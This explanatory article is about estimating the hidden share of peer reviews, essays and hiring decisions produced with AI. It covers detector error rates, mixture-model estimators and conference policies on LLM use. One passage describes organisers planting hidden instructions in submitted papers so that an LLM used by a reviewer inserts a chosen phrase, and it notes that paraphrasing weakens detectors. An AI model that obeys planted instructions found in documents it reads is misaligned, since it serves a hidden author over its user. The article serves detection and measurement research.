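# Estimating the hidden share of institutional work done by AI systems

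## Why a total can be estimated when single cases cannot be proved

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a review of a scientific paper, sort job applications or mark an essay within minutes. Some reviewers, recruiters and teachers use them for this work without telling the institution that relies on their judgement. Researchers try to estimate the hidden share, written π, which is the true proportion of units (sentences, documents, people or decisions) in which somebody used AI in a specified way.

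The best-documented cases come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose any LLM use and punishes those who don't. NeurIPS, another such conference, forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots. Its organisers hid instructions to LLMs in the 2026 submissions to catch those who did, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

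Universities have the same difficulty with student essays. In February 2026 Washington State University (WSU) cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, software that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. WSU's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026), a memo to instructors, lists false alarms among the reasons. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports the memo's calculation that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked in one term. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

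WSU could hardly convict a student on evidence like that, but it could have used the same output to estimate how many essays AI had written, provided it knew how often the detector was wrong.

### Reading a detector's count

Suppose a conference collects 1,000 reviews and reviewers used AI to write 100 of them, so π is 10%. The organisers do not know this. They run a detector and get the following result.

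| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written without AI | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All reviews | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of true AI cases that a method flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the proportion of true non-AI cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 5%. The organisers see only the bottom row, which gives them the apparent share, the proportion flagged before any correction, of 12.5%.

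More than a third of the flagged reviewers in this example did nothing wrong. But the apparent share is only two and a half percentage points too high, because the 20 missed cases offset some of the 45 false alarms.

The two errors do not always offset each other so well. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them written by AI, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and about 495 of the 9,900 human ones. A flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI work, and the apparent share is 5.9%, almost six times the true share. If AI wrote half the essays, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones. A flagged essay then has a 95% chance of being AI work, and the apparent share is exactly 50%. A raw count can therefore mislead badly where AI use is rare, but anyone who knows the false positive rate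 can predict the surplus and remove it with a short formula.

### What an accusation demands

NeurIPS 2025 gathered over 75,000 reviews. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) calculate that at this scale a false positive rate of 0.1% can mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and a rate of 3% can mean 2,250. But those 75 reviews add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the estimated total, so organisers who should have reported 10% would report 10.1%. Even the 3% rate distorts the estimate only a little if the organisers have measured it and can subtract its effect.

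Organisers who intend to punish people need a much stricter standard than a low average false positive rate. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues for controlling the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole batch. With 75,000 reviews and a false positive rate of 0.1% per review, at least one false flag is almost certain. Holding that chance to 5% requires a false positive rate of about one in 1.5 million. ICML, a third machine-learning conference, adopted this approach in 2026, and its chairs put the family-wise rate at 0.0001 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They had reason to be strict because they also rejected papers that the offending reviewers had submitted.

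An average error rate can also hide the fact that some writers are misjudged more often than others. Rao and colleagues point out that if a detector relies on some habit of style, a reviewer who happens to write that way will be falsely flagged every time. Schnell recounts an extreme case from 2023, when Weixin Liang and co-workers ran seven detectors over 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays, all of which were written by humans. Accusations based on such results would be unjust to particular people, but an estimate of the total can correct for the errors if the texts used to measure the error rate come from the same mix of writers as the texts under study.

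Missed cases matter more for estimating a total than for punishing individuals. A conference that punishes only the offenders it is sure of does not need to know how many others it missed, but it would need to know that to estimate the total. If a method flags 5% of reviews and nobody knows whether it catches 90% or 30% of cases, the hidden share could be under 6% or nearly 17%, even with no false alarms.

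### How weak signals add up

A marker word is a word that AI systems use much more often than human writers in the same setting. If a marker word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and AI wrote a tenth of all sentences, then a sentence containing the word has about a 36% chance of being AI work. A sentence without it has about a 9% chance, almost the same as the 10% chance before checking for the word. Neither result is strong enough to prove who wrote a particular sentence.

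The proportion of sentences that contain the word, f, depends on the hidden share, π, as f = 0.02 + 0.08π. If π is 10%, about 280 of 10,000 sentences should contain the word. An analyst who counts 280 can solve for π = (f − 0.02) / 0.08 and recover 10%. Chance variation gives f a standard error of about 0.165 percentage points, which becomes about 2.1 points on π after dividing by 0.08. With only 100 sentences, the standard error on π would be about 21 points, and the estimate would be useless.

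The calculation assumes that each sentence is independent of the others, but a reviewer who uses AI for one sentence probably uses it for the next. If every review had 26 sentences and its reviewer used AI for all of them or none, the standard error would rise to about 2.5 points.

The same word is much less reliable as evidence against a single reviewer. A rule that flags every 26-sentence review with three or more occurrences would catch just under half of the reviews written entirely by AI. It would also wrongly flag about 1.5% of the human ones, or about 1,100 out of 75,000.

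Saha and colleagues found this pattern in a test collection they built from genuine reviews from 2017 or earlier and reviews they had LLMs polish or write. They scored each review by how closely it resembled several LLM-written reviews of the same paper. The scores differed between groups with more and less AI involvement, but the groups overlapped so much that many human-written reviews polished by an LLM scored the same as reviews written entirely by AI.

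A larger sample reduces only chance error. If human writers start using the word more often, raising their rate from 2% to 2.4% while the calculation still assumes 2%, the estimate in the example rises from 10% to 14.5%, and adding another million sentences will not correct it. Most of the serious disputes about these estimates concern systematic errors like this.

### When the two kinds of text converge

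The theory starts from the overlap between human and AI writing. Total variation distance (TV) measures the gap between two sources. It is 0 when both produce each text equally often and 1 when no text could come from both. Schnell explains that when human and AI texts are equally common, the best possible detector errs at a rate of ½(1 − TV). For one sentence judged by the marker word above, TV is 0.08, so the best detector would be wrong 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

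*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the pessimistic reading of this fact. The quality of the best possible detector falls as TV falls, and TV has to exceed 0.5 before a detector can score above 0.9 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accusing someone in a single case requires a higher TV, because sensitivity can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV. Catching 90% of cases with 1% false positives therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. The paper also found that estimated TV shrinks as language models become more advanced.

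Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the pessimistic result concerns one sample. Given n independent samples that all come from the same source, the smallest achievable error falls exponentially as n grows, unless the two distributions are identical (TV of zero). The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier scored 73% on the same scale when it judged one passage, and 97% when it judged two passages from the same source together. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, though it still improved with longer text. These tests used models from 2023 and earlier, so the exact figures are probably more dated than the mathematics.

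Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, and that seems right, but they leave a gap for institutions. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind something like a social media account, where every post has the same author and an investigator can keep collecting posts. A peer review is short, about 350 words in the data of Saha and colleagues, and an investigator cannot collect more reviews from the same sitting. A conference has tens of thousands of reviews, but they come from a mixture of sources, which breaks the assumption that all the samples share one source.

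*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives the relevant theorem for the mixture. The theorem assumes that each item in a pile is AI text with probability π and human text otherwise, that the items are independent, and that the analyst knows both distributions exactly. If the two distributions also differ by some minimum amount on every possible text, the error in the estimated share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. The analyst never has to decide which items AI wrote. The theorem is useful for this rate of improvement, but its bound on the error is loose. For the marker word and 10,000 sentences, the bound is far above 100 percentage points, while the direct calculation gave an error of about two.

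This approach also fails if AI and human text have identical distributions. If AI sentences contained the marker word in 2% of cases, as human ones do, the expected count would be the same whether π was zero or 100%, so no amount of text would be enough to estimate π.

### Four ways to get at the total

Liang and colleagues use a mixture estimator, which treats a body of text as a blend of human and AI writing. The analyst starts with reference samples known to be human-written or AI-generated, then looks for the blend that best matches word use across the whole body of new text. The marker-word calculation is the simplest version of this method, and the full version combines hundreds of words in one likelihood.

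A second approach still uses a detector but corrects its count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats a detector score as a noisy measurement of something that cannot be observed directly, rather than as a label. The analyst takes the share of texts the detector flags and corrects it using the detector's error rates on texts of known origin, such as web pages from before capable language models existed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those test texts resemble the texts in question.

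With planted instructions, the institution creates the evidence itself. Organisers put hidden text in a document that tells an LLM to include a chosen phrase in its output, and then search the reviews for that phrase. If they pick the phrase at random, the chance of a coincidence does not depend on how people write, so the method suits accusations. It is less suited to estimating totals, because a reviewer can notice the instruction or reword the output, and an LLM can ignore it. ICML's chairs concede that they may catch only the most careless reviewers, those who upload the file and paste back the result. Some reviewers also resent the method. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who found the prompts in his NeurIPS assignments, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects".

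The remaining approach is to ask people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) draws on an anonymous survey in which 1,486 ICML reviewers reported their own use of LLMs. A survey measures what people are willing to report, which can include uses that leave no mark on the text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a paper. People who broke a rule have reason to lie even when the survey is anonymous. Protected questions reduce that reason because no single answer reveals whether the respondent did the sensitive thing. For instance, a private coin toss may determine some of the replies. The researcher knows how often the coin determines the reply and can subtract its effect from the total, much as WSU could have subtracted its detector's false alarms. In hiring and grading, where a decision may leave no text except a rejection or a mark, asking is one of the few methods available.

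## Deciding what to count

Published figures for AI use in ICLR 2024 reviews range from about a tenth to about a half. Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that reviewers had used AI on at least 15.8% of the reviews, and found that 49.4% of the submitted papers had received at least one such review. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of sentences, the second of reviews and the third of papers. Most disagreement between published estimates begins with a difference in what is being counted.

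Anyone who sets out to estimate a hidden share has to settle the unit, the kind of use, the population and the period.

### The unit

The unit can be a sentence, a document, a person or a decision. Suppose 100 reviewers write four reviews each, and every review has 24 sentences. Twenty reviewers use AI on one review, six on two and four on all four, and AI writes half of the sentences in each of these 48 reviews. AI was then used by 30% of reviewers and in 12% of reviews, and it wrote 6% of sentences.

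| Unit | With AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Reviews | 48 | 400 | 12% |
| Sentences | 576 | 9,600 | 6% |

The shares of reviews, reviewers and sentences are all correct answers to the question of how much reviewing involves AI, but an analyst can't convert one into another without more information. Knowing only that 12% of the reviews involved AI, an analyst can't tell whether 12 people used it for all their reviews or 48 people used it for one each. The share of sentences could be anything up to 12%, or higher if AI-assisted reviews are longer than the others.

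Decisions can also be counted. If the 400 reviews cover 100 papers, with four reviews each, the 48 AI-assisted reviews could bear on as few as 12 papers or as many as 48. Latona and colleagues' figure of 49.4% of papers with at least one AI-assisted review is mostly a result of this arithmetic. Papers at ICLR 2024 received 3.8 reviews on average, so if 15.8% of reviews involved AI and were spread randomly across papers, about 48% of papers would have at least one. The 49.4% therefore adds little to the 15.8% as a measure of reviewers' habits. It is still the better figure for judging how many decisions AI might have affected. The same researchers estimated that an AI-assisted review raised the acceptance rate of borderline papers by 4.9 percentage points.

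Larger units also need a rule for cases that are only partly AI-written. Latona and colleagues counted a review as AI-assisted when GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the probability of human authorship below 50%. A review that is half AI text could fall on either side of that line. Counting sentences avoids some of this problem, although Liang and colleagues chose the sentence mainly because it gave slightly better results than the whole review in tests on mixtures of known composition.

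### The kind of use

Reviewers can use an LLM for anything from correcting punctuation to doing the entire review. Saha and colleagues built a test collection that gives a convenient scale of assistance. The table below compares that scale with the two policies that ICML ran side by side in 2026.

| Step | What the reviewer supplies | What the AI system supplies | ICML Policy A | ICML Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
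| Human only | Assessment and full text | Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI-polished | Assessment and full text | Grammar, flow and clarity | Forbidden | Allowed |
| AI expansion | Key points | A full review built on those points | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Full AI draft | The paper and a prompt | Assessment and full text | Forbidden | Forbidden |

ICML's Policy A, labelled "Conservative", reads "Use of LLMs in any stage of reviewing is strictly prohibited". The only exception is inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B, labelled "Permissive", allowed reviewers to use LLMs to "help understand the paper and related works, and polish reviews", but prohibited "Delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs". Reviewers therefore could not ask an LLM to assess the paper's quality, find its strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points, an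 outline or questions for the authors, or write the full review. They also could not ask for a summary of the paper.

The line between polishing and summarising was a compromise. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that the organisers ruled out summaries because their top priority was to keep people responsible for evaluating papers. The organisers were much less sure about polishing, because allowing it would prevent them from using certain detection tools. But about 70% of the past reviewers they surveyed said they were likely to use LLMs for this, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them.

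Neither text settles how to treat a review that a chatbot writes from a reviewer's five bullet points. The key points are the reviewer's own, which Policy B requires, but the LLM writes the full review, which Policy B forbids. Kim, Deng and colleagues, in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, treat this as a use the policy does not explicitly cover, and nearly 23% of the Policy B reviewers they surveyed said they had done it. Saha and colleagues count it as a violation of rules that permit only polishing. In their collection, the key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews averaged 679, so the LLM could have added a lot of material.

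Polishing can also add content without the reviewer intending it. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs tend to add new content if the reviewer attaches the paper, doesn't ask the LLM to preserve the content, or sets a word limit above the length of the draft, which LLMs often treat as a target. A reviewer who honestly reports "polishing only" may therefore have submitted points that came from the LLM.

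Violation rates are not comparable between venues with different rules on LLM use. Kim and colleagues' overview of conference and journal policies lists CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, among those that ban LLMs outright. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and the journal *Nature* allow help with language, and NeurIPS 2025 also allowed help with background concepts. A review polished with an LLM would therefore be a violation at CVPR but acceptable at CHI.

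The choice of which level of AI involvement to count can more than double a headline figure. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports results from a detector that his company sells. The detector sorts reviews into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, but detected some AI involvement in more than half. Saha and colleagues suspect that the 21% includes reviews with substantial human input, because the company's detector labelled over 90% of their expanded reviews as fully AI-generated.

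### The population and the period

Liang and colleagues applied one method to several sets of reviews. They estimated ChatGPT use at 10.6% of sentences for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, but found no significant sign of it in reviews for the Nature portfolio of journals. The conference figures therefore don't describe peer review in general. Applying an estimate to a similar venue is safer, though still a conjecture. Latona and colleagues point out that the reviewer pools of ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023 overlapped by 53.4%, and suggest that similar patterns might hold at both. Researchers who study articles rather than reviews also have to decide which sections to include, since the share may differ between the abstract and the methods section of a biomedical article.

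Exclusions also change the population. The ICML survey excluded reviewers caught breaking the LLM rules, about 1–2% of the total, so its results cover only reviewers without proven violations.

The year in a conference's name may not be the year its reviews were written. ICLR 2026 reviews were public in November 2025, so a chart that dates them to 2026 would place them several months too late. Timing also matters within a round of reviewing. Liang and colleagues found that estimated ChatGPT use rose sharply in the last three days before the deadline, so a sample of early reviews would give too low a figure for the whole round.

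The share of people who have used AI can depend on the length of the period counted, even when behaviour stays the same. If a new random tenth of reviewers uses AI at each conference, about 27% will have used it at least once after three conferences, but if the same tenth uses it every time, the figure stays at 10%.

### Text share and judgement share

Most of the methods introduced so far examine text, but institutions usually care more about who made the judgement. The text share is the proportion of units in which AI wrote the words, and the judgement share is the proportion in which AI formed the assessment or made the decision. Either share can be larger than the other, as these invented cases show.

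| Setting | The person decides and AI writes | AI decides and the person writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | A reviewer finds a flaw in a proof and asks a chatbot to write it up | A reviewer asks a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses and retells them in their own words |
| Hiring | A recruiter reads the applications, chooses whom to reject and has AI write the letters | A recruiter rejects the applicants whom an AI system ranked lowest and writes the letters personally |
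| Grading | A teacher settles on a mark and has AI write the feedback | A teacher copies a mark from a chatbot and writes the comments by hand |

A text method can detect reviews that AI wrote, but it will miss those in which AI judged the paper and the reviewer wrote the review. Suppose that, out of 100 reviews, AI both judged the paper and wrote the review in 10, only wrote the review in 20, and only judged the paper in five. The text share is 30% and the judgement share is 15%. A perfect text method would report 30%, which includes the 20 reviews in which the reviewer judged the paper and omits the five in which AI only judged it.

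Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to measure how much of the content in LLM-worded peer reviews came from the human reviewer. They took 12,660 human reviews, mostly from ICLR between 2017 and 2021, and had three LLMs either paraphrase them or expand a few of the reviewers' criticisms into new reviews. GPT-4o then compared each resulting sentence with the reviewer's original material. In the paraphrased reviews, 82% to 91% of sentences made points that came fully from the reviewer, depending on the LLM. In the expanded reviews this fell to between 7% and 27%, and most of the remaining sentences mixed the reviewer's point with something the LLM had added. Only 3% to 9% of sentences in either group made points that came entirely from the LLM. An LLM assigned these labels, so they contain errors. But a count of AI text would treat all these sentences alike,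 because an LLM worded every one of them.

Zou and colleagues also trained models to identify who had contributed each point. The models scored about 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, but only about 60% after the researchers rewrote the AI-written test sentences to remove habits of style. The drop suggests that the models had mostly learned to recognise AI wording. Some signal remained. Human reviewers drew on knowledge from outside the paper in 28.0% of their points, compared with 2.7% for the LLMs, though a stronger LLM that can search the literature might well close that gap. The researchers left out reviews in which a person had edited an AI draft, because they saw no reliable way to collect realistic examples, so their results provide little evidence about the cases in the right-hand column.

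Review scores offer indirect evidence of whether reviewers leave the judgement to AI. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and argues that reviewers must be handing over the assessment as well as the writing, since polishing alone should not change the score. Latona and colleagues similarly found that AI-assisted reviews gave the same paper 0.14 points more, on a ten-point scale, than human reviews did. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers, and those who use AI may be more generous or less sure of themselves. When ICML randomly assigned willing reviewers to Policy A or Policy B, the two groups gave nearly identical scores, although the policy changed the behaviour of only some reviewers. The score gap is consistent with Emi's explanation but does not establish it.

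Records of what reviewers thought before they consulted an LLM would be better evidence. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with an LLM to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Organisers could compare that assessment with the final review. But a reviewer who takes the verdict from a chatbot and writes every word themselves does not have to submit an original assessment. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* logs every exchange between participating reviewers and an LLM. These logs would show who asked for a verdict, but they cover only volunteers who know about the logging.

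Even a complete log would leave some cases open. One respondent to the ICML survey admitted they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Researchers estimating a judgement share have to decide whether to count such cases, or only those in which the person adopted the AI system's verdict without first forming their own.

### Stating the quantity

A usable statement of the quantity names the unit, population, period and kind of use in one sentence:

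*π is the proportion of [units] in [population], during [period], in which [who] used AI to [kind of use].*

When the unit is a person, the statement should also give a minimum, such as "at least once". For the estimate by Liang and colleagues, π is the proportion of sentences in reviews submitted to ICLR 2024 that a reviewer used an LLM to write or substantially modify. For a judgement share at ICML, π might be the proportion of reviews written under Policy B in 2026 in which the reviewer asked an LLM to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. A company could define π as the proportion of job applications rejected between January and June 2026 in which the recruiter relied on an AI ranking without reading the application.

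## Comparing a body of text with human and AI reference samples

An analyst who knows how often one marker word appears in human and in AI sentences can estimate the hidden share by counting that word in the text. Liang and colleagues did the same with all the non-technical adjectives in peer reviews, and several later studies of scientific writing have used their approach. The method works well on text that resembles the reference samples. If the samples come from the wrong AI model, the wrong prompt or the wrong group of writers, the estimate can be off by a factor of two, and the usual margin of error does not reflect this.

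### From reference samples to an estimate

The team started with reviews that people had certainly written. ICLR makes its reviews public, so they took about 40,000 from its 2018 to 2022 conferences, all written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They set aside for testing the 18,564 reviews from ICLR 2023, which also predate ChatGPT.

To produce AI reviews for comparison, the researchers then gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the text of a paper and told it to write a review under set headings, such as strengths and weaknesses. Human and AI reviews of similar papers, written to similar instructions, should differ mainly in who wrote them. If the AI reviews covered different subjects or followed a different format, the estimate would mix those differences up with signs of AI.

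The team used adjectives because other kinds of word gave less stable results. For each adjective t, they calculated p(t), the proportion of human sentences that contain it, and q(t), the proportion of AI sentences that contain it. They excluded technical terms that authors had listed as keywords, because these depend on a paper's subject. Some adjectives became much more common after ChatGPT's release. In ICLR 2024 reviews, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

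These rates give a probability for any sentence x. The method treats each adjective as present or absent, independently of the others, so the probability of x among human sentences is

P(x) = [product of p(t) over the adjectives in x] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x]

The probability among AI sentences, Q(x), is the same product with q(t) in place of p(t). The product treats adjectives as independent, although some tend to appear together. There are far too many possible sentences to measure the probability of each one, so we use this approximation, which needs only one rate per word.

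If AI wrote a proportion π of the sentences, a sentence picked at random has probability (1 − π)P(x) + πQ(x). The log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of this probability over every sentence in the text under study:

L(π) = Σ log[(1 − π)P(xᵢ) + πQ(xᵢ)]

The estimate is the value of π between 0 and 1 that maximizes L(π). L(π) has only one peak if P and Q are known, but the split may not be unique otherwise.

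The team used the bootstrap to calculate the margin of error. A computer drew sentences at random from the text, putting each one back, until it had a sample as large as the original, and then estimated π from that sample. It did this 30,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

### A worked example with two words

Suppose the vocabulary has only two adjectives. Human writers use the first in 2% of sentences and the second in 5%, while AI systems use them in 10% and 15%. An analyst has 1,000 new sentences and sorts them by which of the two adjectives they contain.

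| Sentence contains | Count | Probability if human | Probability if AI | AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 15.00 |
| Only the first | 26 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 | 4.47 |
| Only the second | 58 | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 2.76 |
| Neither | 914 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.82 |

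Dividing every probability by the human one does not move the peak, so the analyst can work with the ratios in the last column:

L(π) = 2 log(1 + 14π) + 26 log(1 + 3.474π) + 58 log(1 + 1.755π) + 914 log(1 − 0.178π)

The first three terms grow with π and the last one shrinks. L(π) is 0 when π is 0, 1.92 at 5%, 2.44 at 10% and 0.65 at 20%, so the peak is somewhere near 10%. At the exact peak the slope is zero, which means that

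28/(1 + 14π) + 90.3/(1 + 3.474π) + 101.8/(1 + 1.755π) = 163.0/(1 − 0.178π)

At π = 10% the left side is 165.3 and the right side is 165.9, so the peak is slightly lower, at 9.8%.

A flat peak makes the estimate uncertain, because many values of π fit almost equally well. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the curvature at the peak. The curvature here is about 400, so the standard error is about 0.05, or five percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 20%. With 100,000 sentences in the same proportions, the curvature would be 100 times as large, so the standard error would fall to half a percentage point. The estimate would still be 9.8%, but the interval would narrow to between 8.9% and 10.8%.

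Single sentences remain uncertain, and even the two that contain both words have only about a 62% chance each of being AI work.

### Tests on mixtures of known composition

Liang and colleagues tested the method by blending old human reviews with AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share for all three machine-learning conferences. In the ICLR 2023 tests, the method estimated 1.6% when the true share was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%, so it overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones. An analyst can use such tests to correct an estimate for text whose AI share is unknown. A result of 10.6% for ICLR corresponds to a true share of about 10%, while a result of 6.5% for CoRL, a robotics conference, corresponds to one between 4% and 5%.

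Ready-made detectors did much worse on the same mixtures. One labelled about 99% of sentences as AI text regardless of the true share, and another labelled almost none. A classifier that the team trained on the same reference reviews gave estimates that were off by up to 11.2 percentage points.

The team also checked which kinds of AI use the method counts. When ChatGPT corrected only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, for example from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR 2023. When an LLM expanded an outline of a human review into full text, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI writing. For these reviews, π therefore includes AI expansion and full AI drafts but not light proofreading. Asking an LLM to improve flow and clarity would probably shift the estimate more than asking it to fix typos.

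In these mixtures the test reviews came from the same model as the reference reviews, which makes estimation easier than in real use. When the team wrote a different prompt for the test reviews, the largest error rose to 3.9 points. When they built the reference from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and tested it on GPT-4 reviews, the estimates were up to 5.4 points too high.

### What the method found in the reviews of 2023

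The conferences show a clear jump after ChatGPT appeared.

| Venue | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% |
| Nature portfolio | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The team built separate reference samples for the Nature figures from those journals' own reviews, and the rise in those figures is within the method's error. EMNLP has no public reviews from before ChatGPT, so nobody can check what the method would have reported for EMNLP reviews known to be written by people.

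For the machine-learning conferences, the jump in 2023 is stronger evidence than any single estimate. The same reference samples gave estimates of 1.4% to 1.9% for every NeurIPS from 2019 to 2022, then 9.1% for 2023. Badly chosen samples could make every estimate too high or too low, but they would not easily produce a sudden rise in one year.

Liang and colleagues also compared groups of ICLR 2024 reviews. The estimate was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied during the discussion with authors and 3.6% for those who replied four or more times. It was 12.8% for reviews without the phrase "et al.", a sign that the reviewer cited other work, and 6.5% for reviews with it. Among subject areas, it ranged from 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning to 20.9% for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Some of these gaps may predate ChatGPT, because reviewers who cite more or work in a different area may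 also choose different adjectives. Running the same comparisons on 2022 reviews as a placebo test would show how much of each gap already existed.

All of these figures are now three years old. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the estimator to later ICLR reviews, one review at a time. They called a review AI-assisted if its estimated share of AI text was above 15%. In the latest conference they studied, 26.65% of reviews were above that threshold, almost double the proportion a year earlier.

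That figure is an apparent share, because it counts reviews that the researchers had labelled one by one. It also cannot be compared directly with the 10.6% for ICLR 2024, which is a share of sentences. For 18,564 human reviews, the published interval was about 0.1 points either side of the estimate. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the interval for one review is about 14 points either side, so chance alone would push some fully human reviews over the 15% line. Sharma and colleagues note that they may also have missed reviews written by other companies' models, because their AI reference came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

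### Choosing the AI reference

Two teams used mixture models to estimate the share of AI text in computer science abstracts on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, in early 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists their results as 35% for January and 18% for February. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives the higher figure as "up to 35%", which probably narrows the gap only slightly. AI use was rising, so it is very unlikely to have halved in a month. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different prompts and models to produce their AI reference text.

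In the two-word example, suppose the analyst had asked the AI system only for light revisions, and the AI rates for the two words had come out at 6% and 10% instead of 10% and 15%. The same 1,000 sentences would then give an estimate of 20%. The first word still appears in 2.8% of them and the second in 6%, but those rates are a fifth of the way from the human rates to the rates for light revision, and only a tenth of the way to the rates for full AI writing.

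The data would fit either an estimate that AI fully wrote a tenth of the text or an estimate that it lightly revised a fifth. The statistical model cannot distinguish these cases because it allows only one kind of AI text. An estimate from this method therefore means little unless the researchers also publish the prompt and name the AI model they used to produce the reference sample.

Some changes to the prompt make little difference. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, found consistent results whether an LLM wrote the reference abstracts directly from the paper's introduction or in two stages, by way of an outline. In both cases, though, the LLM wrote the whole abstract.

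The choice of model and vocabulary can matter a good deal. Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other kinds of words, and with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

| Reference | ICLR 2023 (before ChatGPT) | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, GPT-4 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Adverbs, GPT-4 | 1.3% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Verbs, GPT-4 | 2.4% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| Nouns, GPT-4 | 2.4% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
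| Adjectives, GPT-3.5 | 3.6% | 16.3% | 24.0% |

The EMNLP estimate ranges from 11.7% to 25.5% depending on the reference, but the interval around each figure is only about half a point either side. The choice of reference therefore adds more than ten times as much uncertainty as sentence sampling. Adjectives did best in tests on known mixtures, which is a reason to prefer the top row, but reviewers in 2023 could have used either model.

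For ICLR, the rows agree better after subtracting the first column, which gives the estimate from each reference when the true share is practically zero. This leaves a rise of 9.0 points for adjectives with GPT-4, 12.7 for adjectives with GPT-3.5, and between 7.8 and 11.1 for the other kinds of word. EMNLP has no such column.

A comparison with a commercial detector is more reassuring. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied both the estimator and the detector from Pangram, Emi's company, to computer science papers from 2023 to 2025. For papers that survey existing research, the estimator gave 21.4% and the detector 20.0%; for other papers, the figures were 14.0% and 11.4%. This agreement makes a large accidental error in either method less likely, though both learn from examples of AI text and could still make the same mistake.

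### Choosing the human reference

The human rates can also be wrong, and the calculation with one marker word showed how far a small error in them can move the estimate. A field whose writers have always favoured marker words would appear to use AI even if nobody there did.

To measure this error in practice, Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran a placebo test on journal abstracts. They divided articles into 234 groups by country and field, sampled up to 2,000 from each group for 2020, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise and rewrite each abstract. They then estimated the AI share of abstracts from 2021, when the true share was practically zero.

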